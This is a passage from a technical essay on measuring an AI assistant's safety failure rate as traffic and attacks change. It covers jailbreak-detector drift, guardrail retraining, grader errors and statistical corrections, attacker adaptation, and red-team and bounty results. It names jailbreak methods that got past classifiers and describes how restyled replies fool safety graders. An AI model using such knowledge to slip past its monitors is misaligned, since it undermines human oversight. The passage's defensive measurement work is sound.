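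Oversampling is also worse for privacy, because it selects more of the conversations that people would least want a stranger to read, such as those about self-harm or drug use. If a language model does most of the labeling, people have to read fewer of them, but someone still has to check a sample of the model's labels.

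## How attacks drift and graders miss them

A traffic-weighted safety rate relies on an automatic classifier to identify attacks, so that they get the right weight, and on an automatic grader to identify unsafe replies, so that the failure rates are right. Both were trained on older examples, so they can miss new kinds of attack and the unsafe replies those attacks produce. The measured failure rate may then fall only because they no longer count some of the failures.

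### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector loses accuracy. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023.

The researchers had no access to a large assistant's attack traffic, so they reconstructed when people used each jailbreak. About 3,000 of the prompts come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. Each template has a slot for a harmful request. The researchers read the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and treated the day a template received the most net votes as the day it first appeared. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws imitated novices, who were more likely to pick templates with many votes. The rest imitated experienced users, who favoured the templates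 gaining votes fastest.

About 900 more jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, with their real dates, so roughly three-quarters of the jailbreaks follow simulated frequencies. The harmless requests came from WildChat. The dates are also approximate, and the researchers discarded 18 forum prompts whose dates conflicted with those of matching templates.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector, a small language model that separates jailbreaks from harmless requests, on the first month of data. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. At first it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but by the last month it missed 5.5%. Over the whole test period it missed about 4%, give or take two percentage points. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the miss rate to 0.3%, the same as retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

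These figures show how a detector ages when attackers don't know about it and don't design jailbreaks to get past it, as Piet and colleagues assume. The data cover only human-written jailbreaks that fit into one message and work with many different harmful requests. They also come from a time when people copied templates from a public website, so 5.5% is not an estimate of how much accuracy a detector would lose in nine months today.

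### Why self-labelling works until the method changes

Training a detector on its own labels can work if attacks change in small steps. Each week the current detector labels the new prompts, and the developer retrains it with those prompts added to its training data. A slightly altered jailbreak still looks enough like the old ones for the detector to flag it. Retraining then teaches the detector the altered features, which helps it recognise the next variation.

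Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, worked out when this succeeds. Suppose a classifier labels every example correctly and with some margin, the distance between an example and the classifier's decision boundary. If no example moves further than the margin, the old classifier still labels all of them correctly, and retraining on enough of those labels can restore the margin. A classifier that already makes mistakes has a weaker guarantee. Apart from sampling error and the lowest loss any classifier could reach, one round of retraining gives

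new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − ρ/γ) × old loss

where ρ is the size of the shift and γ is the margin. The loss counts mistakes in full and narrowly correct answers in part. Even a tiny shift allows the loss to double, and a shift of half the margin allows it to quadruple. Over forty weekly updates this limit guarantees nothing, so the good result on the 2023 jailbreaks must mean that their drift was much gentler than the worst case.

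Kumar and colleagues also tested the idea on American school portraits. A classifier trained to tell male from female students in photos from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on photos from that period but only 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Retraining the classifier on its own labels for the later photos raised its accuracy on them to 77%. Retraining it in steps through the years in between instead raised that accuracy to 84%.

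Gradual self-labelling needs the attacks themselves to change in small steps, so a slow rise in a new method's share of attacks is not enough. It didn't help when Kumar and colleagues mixed in a growing proportion of images from the final period. A new kind of jailbreak that grows from 1% to 50% of attacks over several months is similar. The detector may miss it at 1% and then train on the missed attacks as examples of harmless requests.

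Piet and colleagues found other limits. When they started with one week of human labels instead of a month, weekly self-labelling caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when they used correct labels, at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. With monthly retraining, self-labelling caught 95.6%, about the same as a detector they never retrained.

They also tested two methods in which a program generates the jailbreak, neither of which appears in the 2023 data. The self-labelling detector caught only 9% and 12% of these prompts. Their alternative, active monitoring, caught 40% and 59%. When a reply is harmful, active monitoring separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it and tries the same jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the replies show at least five kinds of harm, it labels the prompt as a jailbreak. Because this test depends on what a jailbreak does rather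 than how it is worded, it can catch unfamiliar ones. On the 2023 data, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks, far fewer than the self-labelling detector.

In the three-group example, gradual drift of the kind seen in 2023 would distort the weights only slightly. If the classifier missed 5.5% of attacks instead of 0.2%, the safety rate R would fall by less than 2 failures per 100,000 requests. The error would be much larger if half the attackers switched to a method that the classifier catches only a tenth of the time. The measured share of attacks would fall from 0.1% to about 0.055%, and R would fall from 58.8 to about 45 failures per 100,000 requests, although the assistant would produce as many unsafe replies as before.

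Self-labelling would also be harder on real traffic because attacks are rarer there. Jailbreaks make up one in six prompts in the 2023 data, so with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 0.5% of the detector's jailbreak labels are wrong. If attacks were one request in a thousand, the same false-positive rate would make half of those labels wrong. People would have to check the flagged prompts before the next round of training, or the detector would need a far lower false-positive rate.

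### Six updates to a guardrail in production

Newer evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a guardrail, a separate model that screens the requests sent to an assistant and its replies. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six updates to the guardrail after the version Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Before each update, the version in use had failed on a threat in customer traffic.

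The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed harmful cases and wrongly blocked harmless ones into a number from 0 to 100. They compare each update with the previous version.

| Update | What triggered it | Harmful and harmless test cases | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 1,039 and 898 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| 2 | False claims about which country owns a territory | 2,034 and 1,795 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
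| 3 | Dangerous advice presented as safety advice | 128 and 56 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 357 and 399 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| 5 | Role-play | 1,260 and 643 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| 6 | Requests disguised as mathematics | 413 and 497 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updates 1, 5 and 6 responded to jailbreak methods. The others added kinds of content that Sangfor had not trained the guardrail to recognise. Sangfor's security team learns of new jailbreaks from customers, internal testing, research papers and online forums, and of missing content categories mainly from customers. An automatic check also looks for conversations unusually far in meaning from the training data and sends the team any cluster of at least 30.

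Once the team confirms a threat, it writes a description and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training cases. Software checks the labels and keeps mainly the cases that the current guardrail gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. Sangfor retrains the guardrail from its base model on everything collected so far. It deploys the new version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

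An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. These times don't include how long a threat is in the traffic before anyone notices it. During that period, a safety rate that relied on the same guardrail would be too low.

The gains carried over to new examples of the same methods. Ming and colleagues tested the guardrail against the three jailbreak methods, with prompts from published attacks that they had not used in training. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so F1 gives the share of attacks caught, *s*, through F1 = 2s/(1 + s). The original guardrail missed about 40%, 30% and 44% of the attacks in the three sets, and the final one missed 11%, 6% and 14%. On six public safety benchmarks, five scores rose slightly and one fell by a quarter of a point.

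Learning one threat helped much less with the next. The first five updates together raised the score on mathematical disguises only from 58 to 69, and the sixth raised it to 97. This is consistent with the theory of self-labelling, since a new attack method isn't a small step from the old ones. In Sangfor's process, people identify the new threat and define its boundary, so the guardrail doesn't have to recognise it unaided.

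An F1 score doesn't show whether a guardrail's errors are mostly missed harmful requests or blocked harmless ones. The original version caught only 43% of the harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of the harmful role-play, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless role-play test cases, a figure that later fell to 1.7%. In a safety rate, misses leave real failures uncounted, while false alarms add failures that didn't happen. The test sets concentrate on difficult cases, so none of these scores is an error rate for ordinary traffic.

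The process still needs people. Between April and June, 15 threats required an update, and the system handled 14 of them. The security team took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after two failed attempts, because the models that generate training cases are weak in such languages. The team also confirms every trigger, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system misleading examples. The guardrail doesn't yet cover attacks spread over several messages. These details come from the company's own account of its product, although it has released the test sets for others to use.

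### How a failing grader looks like progress

A grader that labels replies can go out of date in the same way. Suppose attacks cause 30 failures per 100,000 requests in both spring and autumn. In spring, the grader's sensitivity, the share of unsafe replies that it labels as unsafe, is 95%. By autumn, its sensitivity has fallen to 60% because new jailbreaks produce replies unlike those it was trained on. If it makes no false alarms, the measured rate falls from 28.5 to 18 per 100,000, an apparent 37% improvement in safety, although the true rate is unchanged.

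A drop in the grader's sensitivity can even hide a real decline in safety. If a better jailbreak raises the true rate from 30 to 45 while sensitivity falls to 60%, the measured rate is 27, slightly lower than in spring.

The 35-point loss is invented but plausible. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of replies could make a safety grader miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. A new model that writes differently could therefore change the measured rate without any new attack. When the researchers altered replies to fool the graders, some graders labelled every harmful reply as safe.

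Graders can also flag harmless replies as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety graders with 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks. It reports that the graders' accuracy often fell close to chance, and that many apparently successful attacks had produced nothing harmful. The researchers labelled only replies that another grader had flagged as harmful. That selection leaves out the easy refusals, which makes the graders look worse than they would on all replies. It also leaves out the harmful replies that the other grader missed, so the study is much better evidence about false alarms than about misses. An analyst therefore can't assume that an ageing grader understates the failure rate.

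### Correcting the measured rate

The correction for mislabelled attacks in the weights also works for failure rates. If *m* is the measured failure rate, *s* the grader's sensitivity and *c* its specificity, the share of safe replies that it labels as safe, the true rate *t* is

t = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed in the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the attack group, 30% of replies are truly unsafe. A grader with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98% would flag 60% of the unsafe replies and 2% of the safe ones, or 19.4% of the group's replies. The correction gives (0.194 − 0.02) / 0.58, which is 30%.

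An analyst who still uses the spring sensitivity of 95% gets (0.194 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 18.7%. The correction barely changes the raw figure of 19.4% but makes it look more trustworthy. The formula still works when the failure rate changes, but only if *s* and *c* stay the same, and a new kind of attack can change both. The grader's output doesn't show when this has happened, so people have to label current replies to find out.

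They need to label replies that the grader passed as well as those it flagged, because all its misses are among those it passed. Random traffic contains too few failures for this, since at 58.8 per 100,000, finding 50 would take about 85,000 labels. In the attack group, finding 50 takes about 170 labels, although this sample will contain too few of the attacks that the traffic classifier misses. With 50 failures, an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the corrected failure rate could be from 24% to 40%. Labelling 1,300 replies narrows that range to about 28% to 33%, if the other quantities are known exactly.

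Specificity can be just as troublesome. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an audit of product recommendations that had only three labels for estimating specificity in one catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Specificity can also change even if attacks stay the same. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on one collection of harmless prompts may produce a different false-positive rate when ordinary traffic changes.

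For ordinary requests, the grader's specificity must be known very precisely. If it is 99.99% instead of 100%, the grader adds 10 false failures per 100,000 replies, about as many as the real failures in that group. A random sample large enough to measure specificity that closely would be too expensive. But the grader flags so few of these replies that people can read all the flagged ones and remove the false alarms, though this won't find the failures the grader missed.

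Error rates estimated from labels on one model's replies may also be wrong for another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined graders that marked two models' answers to exam questions. The denominator of the correction, *s* + *c* − 1, measures how well a grader separates good answers from bad, and a small denominator magnifies any error in *s* or *c*. For one grader marking biology answers, it was 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. In one comparison, applying a single set of error rates to both models made the better model appear worse with high confidence. An analyst who compares a new release with the old one should therefore label replies from both.

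Fiedler also found that the correction described earlier, which adds the difference between human and machine labels on a small sample, was more stable when the grader was poor. This correction also needs fresh labels for each model.

No correction can recover the true failure rate from a measured rate of zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automatic quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check reported no failures in 100 test conversations, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. If there are no false alarms, the formula divides zero by the sensitivity and returns zero, however many failures the check has missed. The grader's comments often described problems, but the check missed them partly because the developers had not connected the grader's scores to the final verdict.

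An archive of human-labelled replies is still useful for checking whether an update to the grader has changed its error rates on those replies. But an unchanged grader would normally get the same score on the archive every time, even while it misses more and more of the replies that new attacks produce.

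## Why new weights cannot keep up with attackers who respond to defences

Even with a perfect classifier and a perfect grader, re-estimated weights describe how people attacked the defences in place when the requests were sampled. People kept using the methods that worked against those defences and dropped the ones that didn't. When the developer changes its defences, it also changes which methods work, and the request mix it has just measured depended partly on that.

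Ordinary drift does not depend on the developer's defences. Coursework requests fall in the holidays whatever the developer does to its safety training, so a newer sample is usually a better guide to next month. The formula for choosing a sampling window assumes this kind of drift, because it treats the weekly drift *d* as a fixed number. When attackers adapt, *d* may stay close to zero for months and then jump in the week of a fix. Frequent sampling shortens the time the weights are wrong, but a sample taken before the fix cannot include the attackers' response to it.

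### A fix that moves the attackers

Suppose attackers have two methods. Method A accounts for 80% of attacks and succeeds 40% of the time, while method B accounts for 20% and succeeds 20% of the time. Overall, 36% of attacks succeed. The developer then finds a fix that cuts A's success rate to 2% and uses the current weights to forecast the new overall success rate.

| Situation | Use A | Use B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Overall success |
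|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 80% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 36.0% |
| Forecast with old weights | 80% | 20% | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Attackers switch to B | 10% | 90% | 2% | 20% | 18.2% |
| They also improve B | 10% | 90% | 2% | 35% | 31.7% |

The fix works exactly as the developer's tests indicated, but failures from attacks fall by 12% instead of the forecast 84%. If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, as in the three-group example, they cause 31.7 failures per 100,000 requests instead of the forecast 5.6.

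New weights measured after the switch would reflect B's larger share but not its higher success rate, and they would be accurate only until the next fix. If the developer now cuts B's success rate to 2% as well, the overall rate forecast from the new weights is 2%, which is correct if attackers have nothing else to try. If they find a method C, the weights will not include it, because nobody had a reason to use it before.

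### When repeated re-estimation settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes those borrowers more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the data that result when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Here θ can stand for a defence and D(θ) for the attacks that people send once it is in place. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss from attack *z* under defence θ, for instance 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. The performative risk of a defence is its average loss on the attacks it provokes:

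PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ)

Before a release, an analyst can only calculate the new defence's loss on attacks that people sent to the old one. Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ_old, θ_new) = average of ℓ(z; θ_new) over z from D(θ_old)

In the example, the fix has a decoupled risk of 5.6% and a performative risk of 31.7%. A deployment simulation also estimates decoupled risk, because it replays old conversations.

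The usual response to changing data is to retrain on the latest data, deploy the result and repeat. If this process settles, it ends at a performatively stable model, which has the lowest possible loss on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Whether it settles depends mainly on ε, the most that the data can move per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. It also depends on two properties of the loss, β, which limits how quickly its gradient can change, and γ, its minimum curvature. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this distance shrinks every round and retraining converges to a single stable model.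 Otherwise, retraining can fail to converge.

Weights can behave the same way. Suppose the developer divides its defensive work between attack methods A and B according to their estimated shares of attacks. Attackers respond, so next month's share of A is 90% minus *s* times the current estimate of that share. Each month the analyst replaces the estimate with the share just observed. This procedure is the retraining process above, with squared loss ½(z − θ)², where *z* is 1 for an attack by A and 0 for one by B. Both β and γ are 1 and ε equals *s*, so the estimates must converge if *s* is below 1.

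| Month | Estimated share of A, s = 0.5 | Estimated share of A, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 80% |
| 4 | 57.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 61.3% | 80% |

In the middle column, the estimates approach 60% and the error halves every month. In the last column, the estimates alternate for ever, although an estimate of 45% would have stayed correct. The analyst has perfect data about the previous month in both cases.

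Changing the estimate in smaller steps can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this field, describes a form of retraining that penalises large jumps. In the last column, moving the estimate only halfway towards each new observation would bring it to 45% in the second month, where it would stay.

A stable estimate can still describe a bad defence. If every attacker used B regardless of what the developer did, and B succeeded 35% of the time, the weights would be right every month but the assistant would keep failing at that rate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best ones when ε is small and the loss meets certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the best available one.

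The convergence result applies only loosely to real attacks. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 has neither the smoothness nor the curvature that the proof requires. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, but attackers remember what they learn. If the developer withdrew its fix for A, some attackers would keep using the improved version of B, so returning to the old defence would not bring back the old traffic.

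A developer can test whether attackers adapt to a fix by first giving it to a random half of its accounts. If the attack mix then changes only in that half, the fix probably caused the change. The comparison would understate the effect if attackers share methods or hold accounts in both halves. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies the related problem of detecting drift that a model's own predictions cause.

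### What adapting costs an attacker

As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out, performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly data respond to a model, where other theories start from what people want. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, took the second approach to spam. Their game has two players. Classifier labels messages as malicious or innocent, and Adversary can alter the malicious ones to get them through. Adversary finds the cheapest set of changes that would fool Classifier, and makes them only if

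cost of the changes < gain from getting through

Suppose an attacker will spend up to 10 units of effort to get an unsafe answer, and disguising a request takes 1 unit with method A and 4 with method B. After a fix blocks A, the attacker switches to B. If a second fix means that any working disguise takes at least 12 units, this attacker stops adapting, but another who will spend up to 50 continues.

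Evading a defence can make the result less useful to the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Similarly, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaking approaches cut an assistant model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied between jailbreaks, though, and Anthropic expects that attackers can find methods that reduce performance less.

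Dalvi and colleagues argue that programs designed to follow drift don't solve this problem, because they allow for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier. They instead work out the adversary's best response to the current classifier, then build a classifier for the messages that would follow. This greatly outperformed ordinary training in their spam experiments. The equivalent for a safety rate is to forecast with the 10% and 90% shares before the switch happens.

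To predict how attackers will respond to a defence, a developer has to know their options and how much effort or money each one takes. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the defender and the attacker know all of this about each other, but conceded that this is unlikely in practice. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that attackers don't have perfect knowledge of a classifier either, and studied how attackers can learn enough about one to get past it. An attacker can learn about an assistant by sending it requests, and the failed requests become part of its traffic.

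### Why retries matter

If each request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker who has a 5% chance of success on each try has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. The per-request success rate can therefore fall while most persistent attackers still succeed. In the next example, attackers used to give up after three tries and now make up to 20, stopping as soon as they succeed.

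| | Old defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| Success per request | 20% | 5% |
| Attackers who eventually succeed | 49% | 64% |
| Average requests per attacker | 2.4 | 12.8 |
| Attacks as a share of traffic | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Failures from attacks per 100,000 requests | 20 | 26 |

The attackers' success rate per request has fallen by three-quarters, but more attackers succeed and the assistant produces more unsafe replies. An analyst who combined the new success rate with the old weight would forecast 5 failures per 100,000 requests. Re-estimating the weight would correct the forecast to 26, but the analyst would still need to count by attacker to find that 64% of attackers succeed.

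If attackers each try a harmful request 20 times, and each try has an independent 5% chance of success, about 64% of them will succeed at least once. Real tries are not independent. If the assistant always answers the same 5% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, repeating a request doesn't help, and only 5% of attackers succeed. If attackers learn from each refusal, more than 64% may succeed. Banning users after five tries would cut the success rate to 23% if tries were independent, provided that banned users don't open new accounts.

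### How much effort testers needed

Much of the public evidence on adaptive attacks comes from government testers and from bug bounties, in which a developer pays outsiders to break its defences. Both groups change their approach until something works, so their results show how much effort it takes to break a defence, but not how many real attackers would make that effort.

Anthropic has tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content. It was mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. In the first bounty, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. None obtained detailed answers to all ten, according to VentureBeat. A public challenge with eight levels followed in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's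 Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats in about a week, and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, so two months without one in the first test didn't mean that nobody could find one. The two tests had different rules and participants, so they don't show that the defence got weaker.

For the next generation of classifiers, Anthropic reports one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which took over 1,700 hours. Someone who knows about a vulnerability can reuse it without repeating the search, so one in 198,000 should not be used as the failure rate for attacks. The average time needed to find a vulnerability is also uncertain, because the estimate rests on a single discovery. If discoveries come at a steady average rate, the data fit anything from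 one per 300 hours to one per 67,000 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has the clearest measurement of change over time. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second required a new jailbreak and took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Safeguards improved much more slowly for some other developers and kinds of misuse, and the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Two models can't establish a trend, but the difference between them shows that an estimate of the effort a jailbreak takes can be badly out of date within six months.

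The effort needed to jailbreak a model in one domain is a poor guide to the effort needed in another. In 2026, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, The Decoder reported. That is close to the earlier seven hours but concerns different requests, so it doesn't show that defences failed to improve.

Hours of human work may also become less informative as testers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common data-centre chip.

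The cost of an attack in money can include both people and computers. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI priced its searches for universal jailbreaks, running 1,500 attacks assembled from publicly documented techniques on each of four models. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for each above $14,200. Defences generally look stronger against a fixed set of attacks than against people who adapt. FAR.AI therefore calls its standard a floor, and someone with a new idea might break either model for less.

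### Attackers who don't adapt, leave or run out of time

Many people who ask for something harmful may never adapt. They ask once, in plain words, and accept a refusal. The evidence for this is thin. The UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, which shows that some attackers have no need to adapt but not how many would if they met a refusal. The share matters a great deal. If a fraction *a* of attackers respond to the fix as in the A/B example and the rest carry on as before, the overall success rate is

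(1 − a) × 5.6% + a × 31.7%

It is 8.2% if a tenth of attackers adapt and 18.7% if half do. A developer could estimate *a* by checking how often accounts send a reworded version of a request the assistant has refused. That estimate would probably be too low because it would miss people who switch accounts.

Other attackers give up or go elsewhere. The support for giving up is mainly theoretical and comes from the cost condition of Dalvi and colleagues. FAR.AI asserts that attackers can move to a weaker model but does not measure how many do. If half the attackers left after the fix and the rest succeeded 31.7% of the time, attacks would cause about 16 failures per 100,000 requests instead of 32. But those who stay are likely to be the most persistent, so their success rate could be higher. This developer's safety rate also improves when attackers move to another company's model, although the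 move makes no one safer.

The best-supported reply is that fast patching shortens an attack's life. Suppose a new method appears every *T* days, succeeds at a high rate for *L* days until the developer fixes it, and at a low rate afterwards. If attackers send the same number of requests every day, the average success rate is

low rate + (L/T) × (high rate − low rate)

If attackers find a new method every 30 days, and the rate is 35% until the method is fixed and 2% afterwards, the average is 24% when a fix takes 20 days and 5.3% when it takes three. With the three-day fix, attackers never stop adapting but have no working method for 27 of every 30 days. The average would be higher if they sent more of their requests on days when a method works.

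Developers search for jailbreaks continuously. Anthropic runs a standing bounty that also accepts jailbreaks already circulating publicly, and OpenAI has said it will keep testing GPT-5.6 automatically while people use it. The UK AI Security Institute attributes progress against biological misuse partly to faster discovery and repair, but also to better safety training and extra monitoring, so its results don't show how much patching contributed. Patches can also fail. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute broke them, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Developers also can't patch copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

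### How to report the adversarial part

A developer doesn't know before release how attackers will respond to a new defence, so it should report attacks separately from the rest of the safety rate. An invented report for the three-group example might look like this.

| Measure | Result | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on ordinary and sensitive requests | 28.8 per 100,000 requests | Traffic from 1 to 28 September |
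| Attacks as a share of traffic | 0.05% to 0.5% | Lowest and highest weeks since January |
| Testers who succeeded within 1 hour | 2 of 20 | Tests from 1 to 9 October |
| Testers who succeeded within 10 hours | 7 of 20 | Same tests |
| Testers who succeeded within 40 hours | 12 of 20 | Same tests |

The attack share is given as a range because it can fall after a fix if attackers leave, or rise if they retry. The best guide to how wide the range should be is how much the share moved in the weeks after earlier fixes, provided the classifier was catching the attacks at the time.

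Multiplying the attack share by the testers' success rate and adding the result to the 28.8 doesn't give a valid overall rate, because the attack share counts requests while the success rate counts people who had a set number of hours. Real attackers also don't divide their time as the testers did. Most may spend a minute on an attack while a few spend weeks, and the overall rate depends on this distribution of effort, which the tests don't measure.

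The report also has to define success. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, a test that others can easily repeat. The report should also measure severity, because a jailbreak that produces one rude joke matters less than one that unlocks a whole field of weapons research. Anthropic has proposed a common framework for severity that, according to Quartz (2026), would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon and how easy it is to discover.

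If no tester succeeds, the developer should report a limit instead of zero. For example, if none of 20 testers succeeds, the share of similar testers who would succeed could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI's "above $14,200" is likewise a limit, in this case a lower limit on cost.

Each result should be listed with the kind of misuse, the version of the defence and the date. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 describes safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and there is no equivalent figure for the new ones. In the table above, a major fix in November would make all three tester results out of date at once. The 28.8 figure could remain usable until ordinary traffic drifts, unless the fix also changes how the assistant handles ordinary and sensitive requests.

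## Whether a fixed test mix can follow changing traffic

A test mix from spring can still give a current safety rate in autumn if only the shares of the request groups have changed. The analyst reruns the same prompts and weights each group's failure rate by its new share of traffic. This doesn't help if people have started asking harder questions or using new attacks, because the test contains none of those requests.

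In the three-group example, the rate starts at 58.8 failures per 100,000 requests.

| Change in traffic | Fixed prompts, old weights | Fixed prompts, updated weights | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks double to 0.2% of requests | 58.8 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| A new jailbreak raises the failure rate on attacks to 45% | 58.8 | 58.8 | 73.8 |
| Email tasks grow to 0.5% of requests | 58.8 | 58.8 | 83.8 |

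The last row is based on the assumption that the classifier counts email tasks as ordinary requests. With the old weights the result is always 58.8, which is right only for the original sampling window. Such a test can still show which of two models would have done better on that window's traffic, if both answer the same prompts and the analyst uses the same weights for both.

### A limit on the error

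Let w_k be the weights in the test and r_k the failure rates on its prompts. Let w′_k and r′_k be the current values for the same groups, counting only requests that fit one of them. A share *u* of all traffic fits none of the groups and has a failure rate r_u. The true rate is now

R′ = (1 − u) Σ w′_k r′_k + u r_u

Subtracting the test's estimate, R = Σ w_k r_k, gives the error:

R′ − R = Σ (w′_k − w_k) r_k + Σ w′_k (r′_k − r_k) + u (r_u − Σ w′_k r′_k)

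The earlier limit based on total variation distance applies to the first sum. Failure rates lie between 0 and 1, so the uncovered requests can't move the rate by more than *u*. Therefore

|R′ − R| ≤ TV × (r_max − r_min) + Σ w′_k |r′_k − r_k| + u

If 0.1 percentage points of traffic move from ordinary requests to attacks, the distance is 0.001. Multiplying that by the 29.99-point gap in failure rates between the safest and most dangerous groups gives a limit of 30 more failures per 100,000 requests. The actual increase equals the limit because the traffic moved between those two groups. If one percentage point moved from ordinary to sensitive requests instead, the limit would be 300 per 100,000 and the actual increase only 9.9.

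Updating the weights removes this part of the error, except for any mistakes in the new weights. To correct the rest, the analyst needs fresh requests. If the analyst grades replies to 200 email tasks and finds 10 unsafe, the failure rate for email tasks is at most 9%, at 95% confidence. The most these tasks could add to the overall failure rate then falls from 500 per 100,000 to 45, and the analyst can give them their own group.

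The effect of a change within a group is harder to bound, because a developer can't tell from the old prompts how much more difficult the new ones are. So even a developer that keeps a fixed test has to grade a small sample of current requests from each dangerous group.

### What updated weights cost

Reweighting can also make the result much noisier. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, 100 of them in a group whose share of traffic rises from 1% to 20%. Each of those 100 prompts now counts 20 times as much as before, and each of the others about 0.8 times. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give about the same precision:

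n_eff = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i² = n / Σ (w′_k² / q_k)

Here v_i is the weight of prompt *i*, *n* is the number of prompts and q_k is the group's share of them. n_eff is then 10,000 / (0.20²/0.01 + 0.80²/0.99), or about 2,150. Adding 2,375 prompts to the group would make the test match the new mix, so every prompt would count equally again.

The formula treats failures as about equally variable in every group, which is a bad assumption for a safety rate. A 10,000-prompt test that matches the traffic in the three-group example has only ten attacks. If attacks double to 0.2% of traffic, the effective sample size falls only to 9,990, but the standard error of R rises from 22 to 34 per 100,000 because those ten prompts now determine most of the result.

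A better test contains more dangerous prompts from the start. With 8,000 ordinary prompts, 1,600 sensitive ones and 400 attacks, the standard error is 12, and it rises only to 13 when attacks double in the traffic. This test has an effective sample size of about 8,300, lower than the proportional test's, but it estimates R nearly twice as precisely. Analysts should therefore calculate the standard error group by group and use the effective sample size only as a rough warning.

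### Four ways to build the test

Leakage occurs when test prompts, or close copies of them, get into the training data, so a model does better on the test than on new requests. It matters as much as the other three criteria in this table.

| Design | Accuracy for current traffic | Comparability over time | Cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
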